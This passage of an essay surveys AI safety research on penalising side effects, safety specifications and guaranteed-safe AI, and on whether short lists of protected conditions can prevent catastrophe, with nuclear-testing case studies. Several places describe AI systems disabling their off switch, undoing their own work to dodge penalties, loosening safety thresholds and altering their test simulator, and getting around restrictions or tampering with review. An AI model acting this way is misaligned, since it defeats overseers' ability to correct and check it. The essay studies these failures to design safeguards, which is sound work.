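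Some AI researchers have tried to turn this concern about lasting changes into a number. Their impact measures penalise a system for changing the world too much, so nobody has to list the harms. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. The penalty only reduces the reward, so it need not rule out the task. A robot that walks through a vase to save a few seconds would lose more reward than it gained, but a robot told to make an omelette could still gain enough reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

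An obvious choice for d is whether the system could still get back to the baseline state. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability instead looks at every state the system could have reached from the baseline and asks how many it has lost. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the system can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. For a set of states S containing |S| members, the measure is

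d(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y in S

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken, which gives eight possible states. A robot can reach all eight from the baseline where every vase is intact. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken. If we ignore how long it takes to reach a state, the penalty is the fraction of states the robot can no longer reach, which is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking all three gives 0.875, so each further vase adds less to the penalty.

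Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a set of other goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. It asks how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the reward for taking action a in state s as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the n other goals

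R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ is the most reward the system could collect by pursuing goal i after the action. Suppose there are two other goals. The first is worth 10 after doing nothing and 4 after the action, and the second is worth 6 after doing nothing and 8 after the action. The average change is (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. If the action earns 5 from the task, its total is 1 when λ is 1 and −3 when λ is 2. Doing nothing earns 0, so the system acts in the first case and does nothing in the second.

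The gain from 6 to 8 counts against the action as much as an equal loss would. Penalising gains helped in one test by Krakovna and colleagues, where a system could disable its own off switch. With a baseline of doing nothing, versions that penalised only lost abilities disabled the switch, while versions that also penalised gains did not. But the penalty also applies to desirable changes, so a catalyst that made the sea better at supporting life would count as having a large impact.

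### Change compared with what

The first Vioxx trial was hard to interpret because it compared Vioxx with another drug that might have had its own effects. Impact measures have a similar problem with the choice of baseline. One option is to compare the present state with the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the system took the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was. The sea also changes by itself, so a planner with this baseline would have a reason to stop changes unrelated to its catalyst.

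A baseline of what would have happened if the system had never acted avoids this interference, but it can lead to offsetting, in which the system undoes its own useful work. In another test, the system earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. With most versions of the penalty, the system took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the system had done nothing. A planner could likewise earn a reward for removing carbon dioxide from the air and then release it again to reduce its penalty.

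The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. This removes the reason for offsetting, since the system receives the penalty for a change only once, at the same moment as the reward. But the baseline alone misses delayed effects. If the system puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the vase is still intact at the time of the comparison, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would not save it. The researchers therefore forecast the effects of the action and of doing nothing, and compare the two. With this change, relative reachability and attainable utility avoided interference and offsetting in the tests.

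The forecasts came from a perfect model of each small simulated world, and nobody has such a model in a new science. In 1930, a forecast of the effects of releasing a CFC would have left out ozone loss because the chemistry was unknown. But relative reachability might still have registered an impact, because nobody could have collected the gas again to restore the old atmosphere. So an impact measure can sometimes detect that a change is permanent without any knowledge of why it is harmful, but only for variables that the model contains.

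Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing crashes. If impact is measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as having no impact.

### The SafeLife experiments

The tests with sushi and vases used tiny grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, describes a harder test based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Turner and colleagues used it to train systems to create grey cells or remove red ones. The grid also contained patterns of green cells, which did not affect the reward and which a system could destroy by passing too close. They counted damage to these patterns as the side effect.

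The AUP system had only one other goal, which a program generated from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The table compares the trained AUP system with one that had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
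| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty worked well even though it contained no information about green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, so even a random goal gives some protection. They also tried a simpler penalty for any difference from the starting grid, much like a rule against altering sea chemistry. In the three tasks without random growth, the system with this penalty caused few side effects but earned less reward than it did with AUP. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

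The results also depended on settings whose effects the researchers do not fully understand. Four or eight goals did worse than one, although more goals had helped in earlier work and were expected to help here. The system became more cautious as λ increased, and eventually it stopped moving. The researchers tested the systems on the same grids used for training, where the systems had been free to make mistakes while learning. They warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

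### Impact measures for newer AI systems

Later researchers have had trouble applying these measures outside simulated grids. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that the measures require the state of the world to be observable, a requirement that is hard to meet for advanced agents in open-ended settings. Much of the original design survives in later work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse.

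Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three limits of AUP: it requires values for all the other goals, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models or simple safety checks. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

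Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, summed over all overseers

Their method raises the weight on this penalty after observing a loss and lowers it when things go well. They prove that, under mild conditions, a large enough weight always makes the system choose the default action. That makes the system safe only if the default is safe, which it is not for Leveson's patients who go without treatment. Waiting for a loss before raising the weight is also a poor approach for something like the catalyst, where a single loss might be permanent.

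Penalties have had some success with language model agents, at least for harms already named. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty on harming that team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among what the paper calls trap favours. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from agents helping less. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions seemed to let agents keep helping while choosing safer ways to do it.

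*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses another broad definition, counting any change that the user did not authorise as a side effect. Across 201 office tasks and 11 leading AI models, such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where the agent achieved its goal. The definition includes changes that nobody thought of in advance, but a program can still check for them because it can replay everything that happened in a simulated office, which is not possible for events in the sea.

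### The catalyst under four definitions

The table shows what each definition of the hazard would mean for the catalyst.

| Hazard | What it admits | What it rejects | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| "toxic to listed fish species" | A catalyst that kills plankton or unlisted fish | A catalyst that poisons a listed species | Toxicity tests on each species |
| "sea chemistry is altered" | Only a catalyst that does nothing | Every catalyst that works | Chemical measurements, though the answer is known in advance |
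| "the sea is in an unsafe state" | Whatever the reviewers believe is safe | Whatever they believe is unsafe | Unspecified, so the planner may end up choosing it |
| "the material persists or spreads after release stops" | A catalyst that breaks down quickly where people release it | Any lasting or far-spreading material, including harmless ones | Measurements of how much remains, where, and for how long |

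The reviewers could narrow "sea chemistry is altered" by adding a baseline and a limit. The hazard would then be a rise in acidity above some amount, compared with the sea without the plan. This would allow the sea to absorb some carbon dioxide. But the reviewers would need to know how much change sea life can tolerate in order to choose the amount, and they would also have to forecast the sea's acidity without the catalyst.

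The definition based on persistence needs limits too, because every material lasts for some time and spreads a little. Suppose the reviewers decide that no more than 1% of the catalyst may remain 100 days after release stops. If half of it breaks down every h days, the share that remains after t days is

(1/2)^(t / h)

The catalyst passes if its half-life is 10 days, because about 0.1% remains after 100 days, but fails if its half-life is 10 years, because about 98% remains. The longest half-life that passes is about 15 days.

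A short half-life also limits how much can build up during the release. If ships spread one tonne a day, the amount in the sea levels off at about 14 tonnes with a half-life of 10 days. With a half-life of 10 years, it keeps rising for decades towards about 5,300 tonnes. The reviewers can work this out without knowing what the catalyst might harm.

The reviewers still have to consider a range of environments, since a powder that breaks down in warm sunlit water may last much longer on a cold, dark seabed. But oceanographers have measured the sea's temperature, light, salt and pressure, so the reviewers have some basis for deciding where the range ends. To assess toxicity, they would have to consider every organism the catalyst might reach, many of which nobody has studied. "Persists or spreads" therefore covers many kinds of harm while requiring reviewers to measure a fairly narrow set of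 things.

CFCs would have failed a test for persistence in the air decades before anyone knew they damaged the ozone layer, as long as someone had measured how long they lasted. But a strict rule against persistence would also have rejected harmless stable gases, and households might have kept refrigerators that used toxic sulfur dioxide for longer.

The rule also misses harm that happens quickly or outlasts the material. A catalyst with a half-life of 10 days could kill everything in a bay within a week, or break down into something worse, like the hypothetical coating for water pipes. The reviewers could extend the rule to the breakdown products, but there will always be some, so they would have to decide which are acceptable. They could fairly easily accept small amounts of a product that is already common in seawater, but they would need to test a new compound's toxicity or require that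 it break down quickly too.

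## Whether a short list of protected conditions could be enough

A limit on how long a material persists covers many kinds of harm but misses some. Reviewers could combine several broad conditions like this one and hope that any plan that could cause a catastrophe would violate at least one of them. Safety engineers already work with short lists of hazards. Leveson writes in her 2011 book that even the most complex system seldom has more than a dozen high-level hazards, and the Handbook advises listing no more than about seven to ten.

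These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because analysts choose how broadly to word each hazard. They could replace an aircraft's whole list with "the aircraft endangers someone", which would be short but useless. The entries on a good short list must be specific enough to check and together cover every serious danger. Aviation engineers have come close to this, but they had decades of accidents to learn from.

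### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, thinks people could write such a list to protect humanity as a whole. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he describes a scheme in which people and AI systems build a scientific model of the world, an AI system searches for a plan, and software checks the plan against the model before anyone carries it out. The scheme relies on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means about duties and prohibitions).

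The hypothesis is that there is a set of features of the world's history over a finite period, each with a value of zero or less, that people can understand and that meets two conditions:

- If all the features stay near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably avoid an existential catastrophe, such as extinction.
- Technologies within the reach of science can, with high probability, keep all the features at zero.

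The second condition rules out lists that would be safe only because they forbid everything. It serves much the same purpose as the Handbook's rule that a hazard must be a state the designers want to prevent.

*Safety First*, a later post about the hypothesis, quotes Dalrymple's picture of how much such a list must contain. He looks for a property Q that fits into this chain:

all principles that humanity's considered values would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

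A plan that obeyed every sound moral principle would satisfy Q, and a plan that satisfied Q would not kill everyone. Q can therefore leave out most of ethics. The post gives the example that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

The analogy is a good one, but it also shows that whoever writes the list has to know what causes the harm. The decibel limit works for every piece of music because loud sound damages the ear whatever the tune. People learned this by studying ears, and someone who had never studied them might have limited pitch instead.

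Dalrymple gives other reasons for optimism. He points out that laws have greatly reduced definitely bad things by drawing increasingly formal lines around them. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), he adds that people don't need to understand a very complex plan if they can check the requirements it has to meet, because requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints. The argument for using STPA on an AI system's plan is similar.

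He also expects that if the hypothesis is false, people will find out before they deploy anything, so the result will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is reasonable if nobody can find a suitable list, or if no plan can satisfy it. But people might find a list that looks suitable and leaves out a necessary condition. They would then approve plans with confidence, and the check itself would not reveal the mistake.

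Dalrymple's 2022 scheme would partly guard against this by having some of its AI systems search for histories that meet every requirement on the list but that people would strongly disapprove of. In the earlier river example, such a search could produce a plan that dries out the wetland, and anyone who saw the result would add the wetland to the list. But the search can only use what is in the model, so in 1930 it would have missed ozone loss.

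Dalrymple did not really design the scheme for plans in new science. In his replies to readers, he says that building the world model would mostly mean consolidating science that people already understand, and that the AI would apply its ingenuity to engineering. That restriction helps, but engineering can also have unknown hazards, as it did with R-12.

### Specifications and world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives a more general version of this kind of scheme. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components. The world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, the safety specification describes what is acceptable, and the verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of violating the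 specification.

A list of protected conditions would be the specification. The world model corresponds to the laws f, the variables and the environments in the earlier notation. It does not have to describe everything, but it should include all the effects that matter to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible.

Dalrymple's way of being cautious is to use a whole set of models, M, and require a plan to pass under all of them:

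P(violation | plan, m) ≤ ε, for every model m in M

Suppose the reviewers of the hypothetical pipe coating allow at most a 1% chance of violating the condition that drinking water stays harmless. Under three models of the coating's chemistry, the chance is 0.1%, 0.2% and 20%. The third estimate is enough for the reviewers to reject the plan, without averaging the estimates or deciding which model is right. But if nobody has thought of the reaction in the third model, the highest estimate is 0.2% and the coating passes.

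The specification in this example was adequate both times. The guarantee failed because M did not include the true chemistry, so a harmful plan can pass even when the short list is complete.

### The research programme in 2026

Dalrymple's ideas became the basis of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify safety.

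The programme has since changed direction. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons in its updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to mathematical tools that any AI system could use. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

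Neither reason is evidence against the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, but the programme is now less likely to test it. Cybersecurity is also a comparatively familiar field for writing specifications. Ammann does expect specifications to become more important. She writes that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme's goals include tools that show these auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

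### Harm as the violation of boundaries

Dalrymple's main candidate for Q is a rule against violating boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border.

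Critch formalises the idea with Markov blankets, a concept from probability theory. Let I be the state of the inside, O the state of the outside and B the state of the boundary. In the simplest version, B is a Markov blanket if

P(I | B, O) = P(I | B)

This means once we know the state of the boundary, the outside gives us no further information about the inside. Things outside a person normally affect them through their skin and senses, but a knife goes straight through to the organs.

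Dalrymple once suggested a score based on this idea, which *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* records. For each citizen i, let bᵢ measure violations of that person's boundaries and rᵢ measure how far they fall short of a baseline share of natural resources. Both are zero at best and negative otherwise. The score for the whole world is

score = the lowest bᵢ or rᵢ of any citizen

If a plan leaves a million people at zero and one person at −5, the score is −5. No benefit to the million can raise the score, so a planner cannot make up for killing one person by helping others.

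The rule could help in an unfamiliar field because it doesn't name any particular danger. The unknown poison from the pipe coating would enter people's bodies, which could count as a violation even though no toxicologist had heard of the poison. But clean water enters their bodies too. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) asks which toxins, and how much of them, someone could feed a person before it counts as a violation, and whether carbon dioxide from breathing near them would count. The reviewers need toxicology again to distinguish the poison from the water. They could instead forbid any new substance from entering anyone's body without consent, but this would also block many harmless materials.

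In the same dialogue, Dalrymple accepts that boundaries are not enough and that people would also have to specify things like clean air, clean water and a manageably small set of other needs. He also agrees that boundaries around nations and institutions may deserve some protection. These are harder to find in a physical model than skin is. The commenter points out that property and town boundaries depend on local law and custom, so somebody has to choose them.

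Some catastrophes might not cross a boundary. In the comments on the 2023 compilation, one reader imagines an AI system that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops. Everyone dies, though the system has not touched anyone. The compilation's author replies that breaking an agreement to support people would be a kind of theft. Dalrymple's resource term might also cover this case, since people with no food or water would probably fall below the baseline.

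Persuasion is a harder case because it reaches people through their ordinary senses. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2023 list worries about AI-generated propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane, and argues that nobody could specify this harm without first specifying human values. Dalrymple replies that his scheme, like impact measures, penalises plans that move the world off its expected course, and that this would steer the search away from propaganda. The commenter is not convinced, because any useful plan changes the future in countless ways and it is unclear how the penalty would single out this harm.

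### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They study an AI system that has a fixed objective and judges its actions only by their outcomes. The true reward, r\*, gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to what the designer wants. The system knows its environment very well but cannot see r\*, so it maximises a proxy reward, r̂, which the designer wrote or the system learned from data.

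They define catastrophe by comparison with two baseline values. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from behaviour chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a highly capable system maximises an objective that was also chosen without that information. Such a robot might rearrange the world to suit a random formula. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V₀ and a point slightly above V̄.

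Their example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns a reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator that tests its code, and the risk of a huge blackout grows. A designer could fix either problem after noticing it, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

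The main theorem puts a lower limit on how much a safe proxy must reveal about the true reward. This is their mutual information, I(r\*; r̂), measured in bits. If the system avoids catastrophe, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward from maximising the uninformed objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as random optimisation gets worse compared with the threshold:

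D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a / b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a) / (1 − b))

The value p is the attainability of the outcome that is easiest to bring about. It is the chance that a capable system trying to produce that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. It also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable.

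A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The system will choose whatever the proxy ranks highest in that group, so the designer has to make sure a safe outcome ranks highest in nearly all of them. Making the system safe 99% of the time takes about 9.8 bits per group, or 9.8 million bits in total.

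That is only about 1.2 megabytes. With a billion groups it would be 1.2 gigabytes, which a designer could still supply. Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers are far larger, because describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For D alone to reach a terabyte in the simplified case, safe outcomes would have to be as rare as about one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. They could be that rare if an outcome is a terabyte of recorded data, because almost every random string of that length is noise. But the estimate is informal, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the numbers are in practice.

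### Whether the theorem applies to a veto

The theorem concerns a system that always acts on its objective, whereas a reviewer can reject a plan. In the grid example, the electricity company keeps the value it has now if the agent does nothing, so a reviewer who rejected every plan would avoid catastrophe without any information about the true reward. The theorem does not rule out a short list that is safe because it rejects many plans. Dalrymple likewise thinks his own scheme is most likely to fail through paralysis, with the AI system doing nothing.

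A veto gives no protection from the plans that pass, though. Suppose a reviewer approves a share a of all plans, with an average value A, and the world keeps its value V₀ after a rejection. The overall average is

V = a × A + (1 − a) × V₀

If V₀ is 0.6 and the threshold for catastrophe is 0.5, the reviewer can approve one plan in six and keep the average value at the threshold even if every approved plan has a value of zero. The rejections make the average look acceptable, but people have to live with the effects of the approved plans.

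The theorem is more relevant to those plans. A planner that looks for the highest-scoring plan that satisfies a list of constraints behaves as if its proxy reward gave any violation the lowest possible score. If the constraints concern outcomes, this is the kind of objective Marklund and colleagues study, and the omitted-attribute model supports a similar warning. Ten hazards described in 100 characters each take up about 8,000 bits, far fewer than the 9.8 million in the simplified case.

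This comparison somewhat understates what a short list can do. A single word such as "toxic" can rule out an enormous number of outcomes, which would be impossible if the rewards of all outcomes were independent. Reviewers also know that the present world is tolerable and that small changes to it usually are too.

Marklund and colleagues prove another theorem, about keeping a system close to safe behaviour. They reward the system for a high proxy score but penalise it for moving away from the best uninformed behaviour. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of optimisation will do better than V₀, as long as some of those uninformed behaviours can turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength or predict the size of the gain. They also accept that limiting a system's capabilities limits its benefits. A planner that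 had to stay close to familiar practice would be of little use in a new science.

### Whether a powerful planner gets around any restriction

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine an argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. One of the argument's premises is that restrictions on what an AI system may do will, by default, fail if the system is powerful enough.

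They illustrate the premise with a robot that must stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person outside to work for it, build a second robot that the rule doesn't mention, or rub out the chalk. It could also do something its designers never foresaw, because they don't fully understand physics or the consequences of the laws they know.

A list of protected conditions is less vulnerable than the chalk circle to the first two tricks. The rule about the circle restricts one robot, but a rule that nobody may come to harm applies whether the robot, its helper or a bribed human does the damage, though the reviewers would still have to foresee the damage. Rubbing out the chalk corresponds to tampering with the review, so the reviewers need their own protection against that. The unforeseen action poses the same problem as the unlisted hazard.

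To test the argument, researchers need a model in which it could turn out to be true or false. Kovarik and colleagues list what such a model must have:

- Things people care about, such as "human" or "harm", must be made of smaller parts. A world with buttons labelled "help" and "harm" would be no use.
- The AI system must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
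- There must be a way around restrictions. The world could contain other agents that respond flexibly, let the system copy itself, place the restrictions inside the world where the system can reach them, or follow laws its designers don't know.
- The people who build the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

A rigorous proof also requires that experts can work out nearly optimal strategies and show that they are nearly optimal. The real world meets every requirement except this one. Simple models can meet it, but meeting each of the other requirements makes a model more complicated. The researchers therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists, because experiments with increasingly powerful AI could themselves be dangerous.

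Whether a short list of protected conditions is enough in a simulated world is a smaller question that might be easier to study. Kovarik and colleagues note that such a world can have laws that its builders keep secret from the AI system's designer. One team could build a world with hidden chemistry, and a second team could write a short list of protected conditions for it. A planner that had learned the chemistry by experiment would look for the best plan the list allows. If harmful plans kept satisfying the list as the planner improved, that would count as evidence against short lists, though the result would depend on how the first team chose the chemistry.

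### Whether catastrophes share a few recognisable conditions

Dalrymple and Marklund's group disagree most about how the dangerous outcomes are arranged. Let C be the set of histories that end in catastrophe, and let Nᵢ be the set of histories that violate condition i. A list of k conditions covers every catastrophe if

C ⊆ N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ

A short list of protected conditions can be enough only if every route to catastrophe passes through at least one of them. If the routes have nothing in common, the list has to grow with the number of routes.

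Marklund and colleagues prove a version of their theorem in which outcomes are grouped into cells, and all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward. The attainability p then refers to cells instead of single outcomes. If ten yes-or-no conditions settle whether an outcome is acceptable, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and a designer could use 1,024 bits to mark which ones are acceptable. The factor 1/p can be at most 1,024, because every outcome falls in some cell.

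The researchers doubt that this kind of structure helps much in practice. They argue that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, and show that if all the outcomes in a cell are exactly equally attainable in a deterministic world, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. This is plausible for a small cell of nearly identical outcomes, but much less so for a cell as large as "everyone still has clean water". A planner might easily bring about one of the countless histories in that cell, even though it could never produce a particular one exactly. The objection therefore fails if large cells like this determine what is safe.

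But the theorem also assumes that the cells are known. Reviewers would have to know which ten conditions matter, and in an unfamiliar field that is what they are trying to find out.

There is some reason to think a short list could cover physical survival. Human bodies need air, water, food and a tolerable temperature, and have to avoid injury, infection, poison and radiation. A new technology can threaten these conditions in new ways, but it doesn't change what a body needs. There is less reason to think a short list could cover losses such as the collapse of an institution or the manipulation of a whole population, because nobody has a comparable account of what keeps a society healthy.

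The closer a protected condition is to the loss, the more routes to that loss it usually covers. But a list can cover a danger without enabling reviewers to predict that a plan will cause it, as with the broader wording of the refrigerant hazard.

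## Judging whether a plan in new science meets its constraints

Suppose an AI system has proposed the pipe coating from the earlier examples, and reviewers have rightly required that drinking water stay harmless. This constraint covers even a poison nobody has identified. But to approve the plan, the reviewers must forecast what the coating will do to the water over several decades, and they don't know the chemistry.

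### When the forecast comes from the planner

The planner can offer its own forecast. It may have a theory of how the coating ages, long calculations, and an estimate that the chance of harm is one in a billion. If the reviewers can't check any of this, their only reason to believe that the water will stay harmless is that they believe the planner. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reviewers should approve a plan only if it will very probably satisfy the constraints.
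2. Whether it does depends on how the world responds to the plan.
3. In a new science, the reviewers can't predict that response themselves.
4. They therefore have to take the prediction from the planner, and their approval is only as good as their trust in it.

If this is right, the constraint achieves less than it seems to. Reviewers who trust the planner could have just asked it whether the plan would hurt anyone. If they don't trust it, asking a more precise question gains them little except an answer specific enough for later events to disprove.

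The planner also has to be honest and correct. A long record of good forecasts is some evidence of both, but people can only build such a record on questions whose answers they can check. That record may not carry over to chemistry that nobody else understands.

The last step, judging whether the plan meets its constraints, is the weakest. Reviewers can sometimes check a forecast they could not have produced, or limit the danger using evidence that doesn't come from the planner. A small trial may also provide evidence, if the plan allows one. Physicists have had to approve several experiments without fully understanding what would happen, and their record shows when this kind of evidence is good enough.

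### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The organisers knew that fallout could harm people. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) explains that the organisers used the winds to predict where harmful fallout might land. They marked out a sector that began 24 kilometres wide, spread at an angle of 30 degrees and extended 800 kilometres from the explosion. The sector was not allowed to include any inhabited island.

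This constraint was sensible, but the forecast behind it was wrong. Within hours, fallout reached several inhabited atolls, where about 665 islanders received excessive radiation doses. The fallout also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The forecast of the bomb's yield was also wrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The usual explanation is that the designers assumed lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, was more or less inert. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg write in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that the designers understood the theory but used too narrow a model, which neglected lithium-7, and that lithium-7 turned out to contribute most of the energy.

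The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the designers simply ignored lithium-7. In the comments on his blog post *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), he says that they were already planning a test with only lithium-7, but were unsure that it would burn well. A list of technical papers from Los Alamos National Laboratory includes one on lithium-7 and "the Puzzle of the Castle Bravo Prediction", so the laboratory's own scientists seem to have thought the error still needed explaining.

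Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the unexpected yield didn't cause the disaster. They say the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because the size of the cloud doesn't depend strongly on the yield. A later test of 7 megatons produced a cloud about 72 kilometres across within ten minutes, three times the initial width of the sector. The wind at the important heights was about 10 degrees off the forecast, which was within the normal error, although the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission claimed that it had changed unexpectedly.

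The organisers also had misleading evidence from an earlier test, Mike, in 1952. Many planners believed that Mike had produced very little fallout. According to Wellerstein, it had produced a lot, but the fallout blew over open sea and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands. Mike's apparent safety was therefore poor evidence of what would happen if fallout blew towards people.

One precaution did work. In December 1953, while still pressing the designers for an official figure, William Ogle, who led the scientific task group, ordered aircraft to keep a distance that would be safe even above 15 megatons, rather than relying on the designers' best estimate. In February, at his staff's request, the designers calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which they did not expect but thought safety planning should allow for. Kunkle and Ristvet think Ogle's caution may have prevented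 immediate deaths. He needed only an upper limit on the bomb's power, not knowledge of how the fuel would behave.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists working on the first atomic bombs feared that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air and eventually burn the whole atmosphere. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reports that calculations by several physicists allayed this fear before the first test in 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument the following year in a report released by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

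They didn't try to predict exactly what would happen to the air. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses, so they compared the largest plausible gain with the loss. Where they were uncertain, their policy was to exaggerate the danger:

- They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. This gave a reaction cross-section (a measure of how readily nuclei react) of 2 barns, when the known reactions of nitrogen with neutrons and alpha particles reached only about an eighth of a barn.
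- They assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy of a particularly energetic reaction between nitrogen nuclei.
- They first assumed that all this energy would stay where the reaction released it and keep heating the air.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, because the air would radiate energy away too quickly for the reaction to sustain itself. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, but only to about 1.6. At that ratio, the exaggerated gains would replace about 63% of the energy lost. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes two further reasons for confidence: only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could reach the necessary temperature, and another process would drain energy from a large volume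 of hot air.

The argument shows how a reviewer can judge a plan without an accurate forecast. If the true reaction rate had been ten times lower than the assumed one, the forecast would have been badly wrong but the conclusion would still have been correct. A best estimate doesn't give this assurance, because it can err in either direction. For Bravo, the equivalent would have been to assume that all the lithium burned as well as possible.

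But to set the bound, Konopinski and his colleagues still had to know which reactions could occur and how hot air loses energy. They acknowledged a remote chance that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. They also noted that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic contamination worldwide. Ruling out ignition did not rule out other disasters, such as fallout, which their calculation did not cover.

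### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

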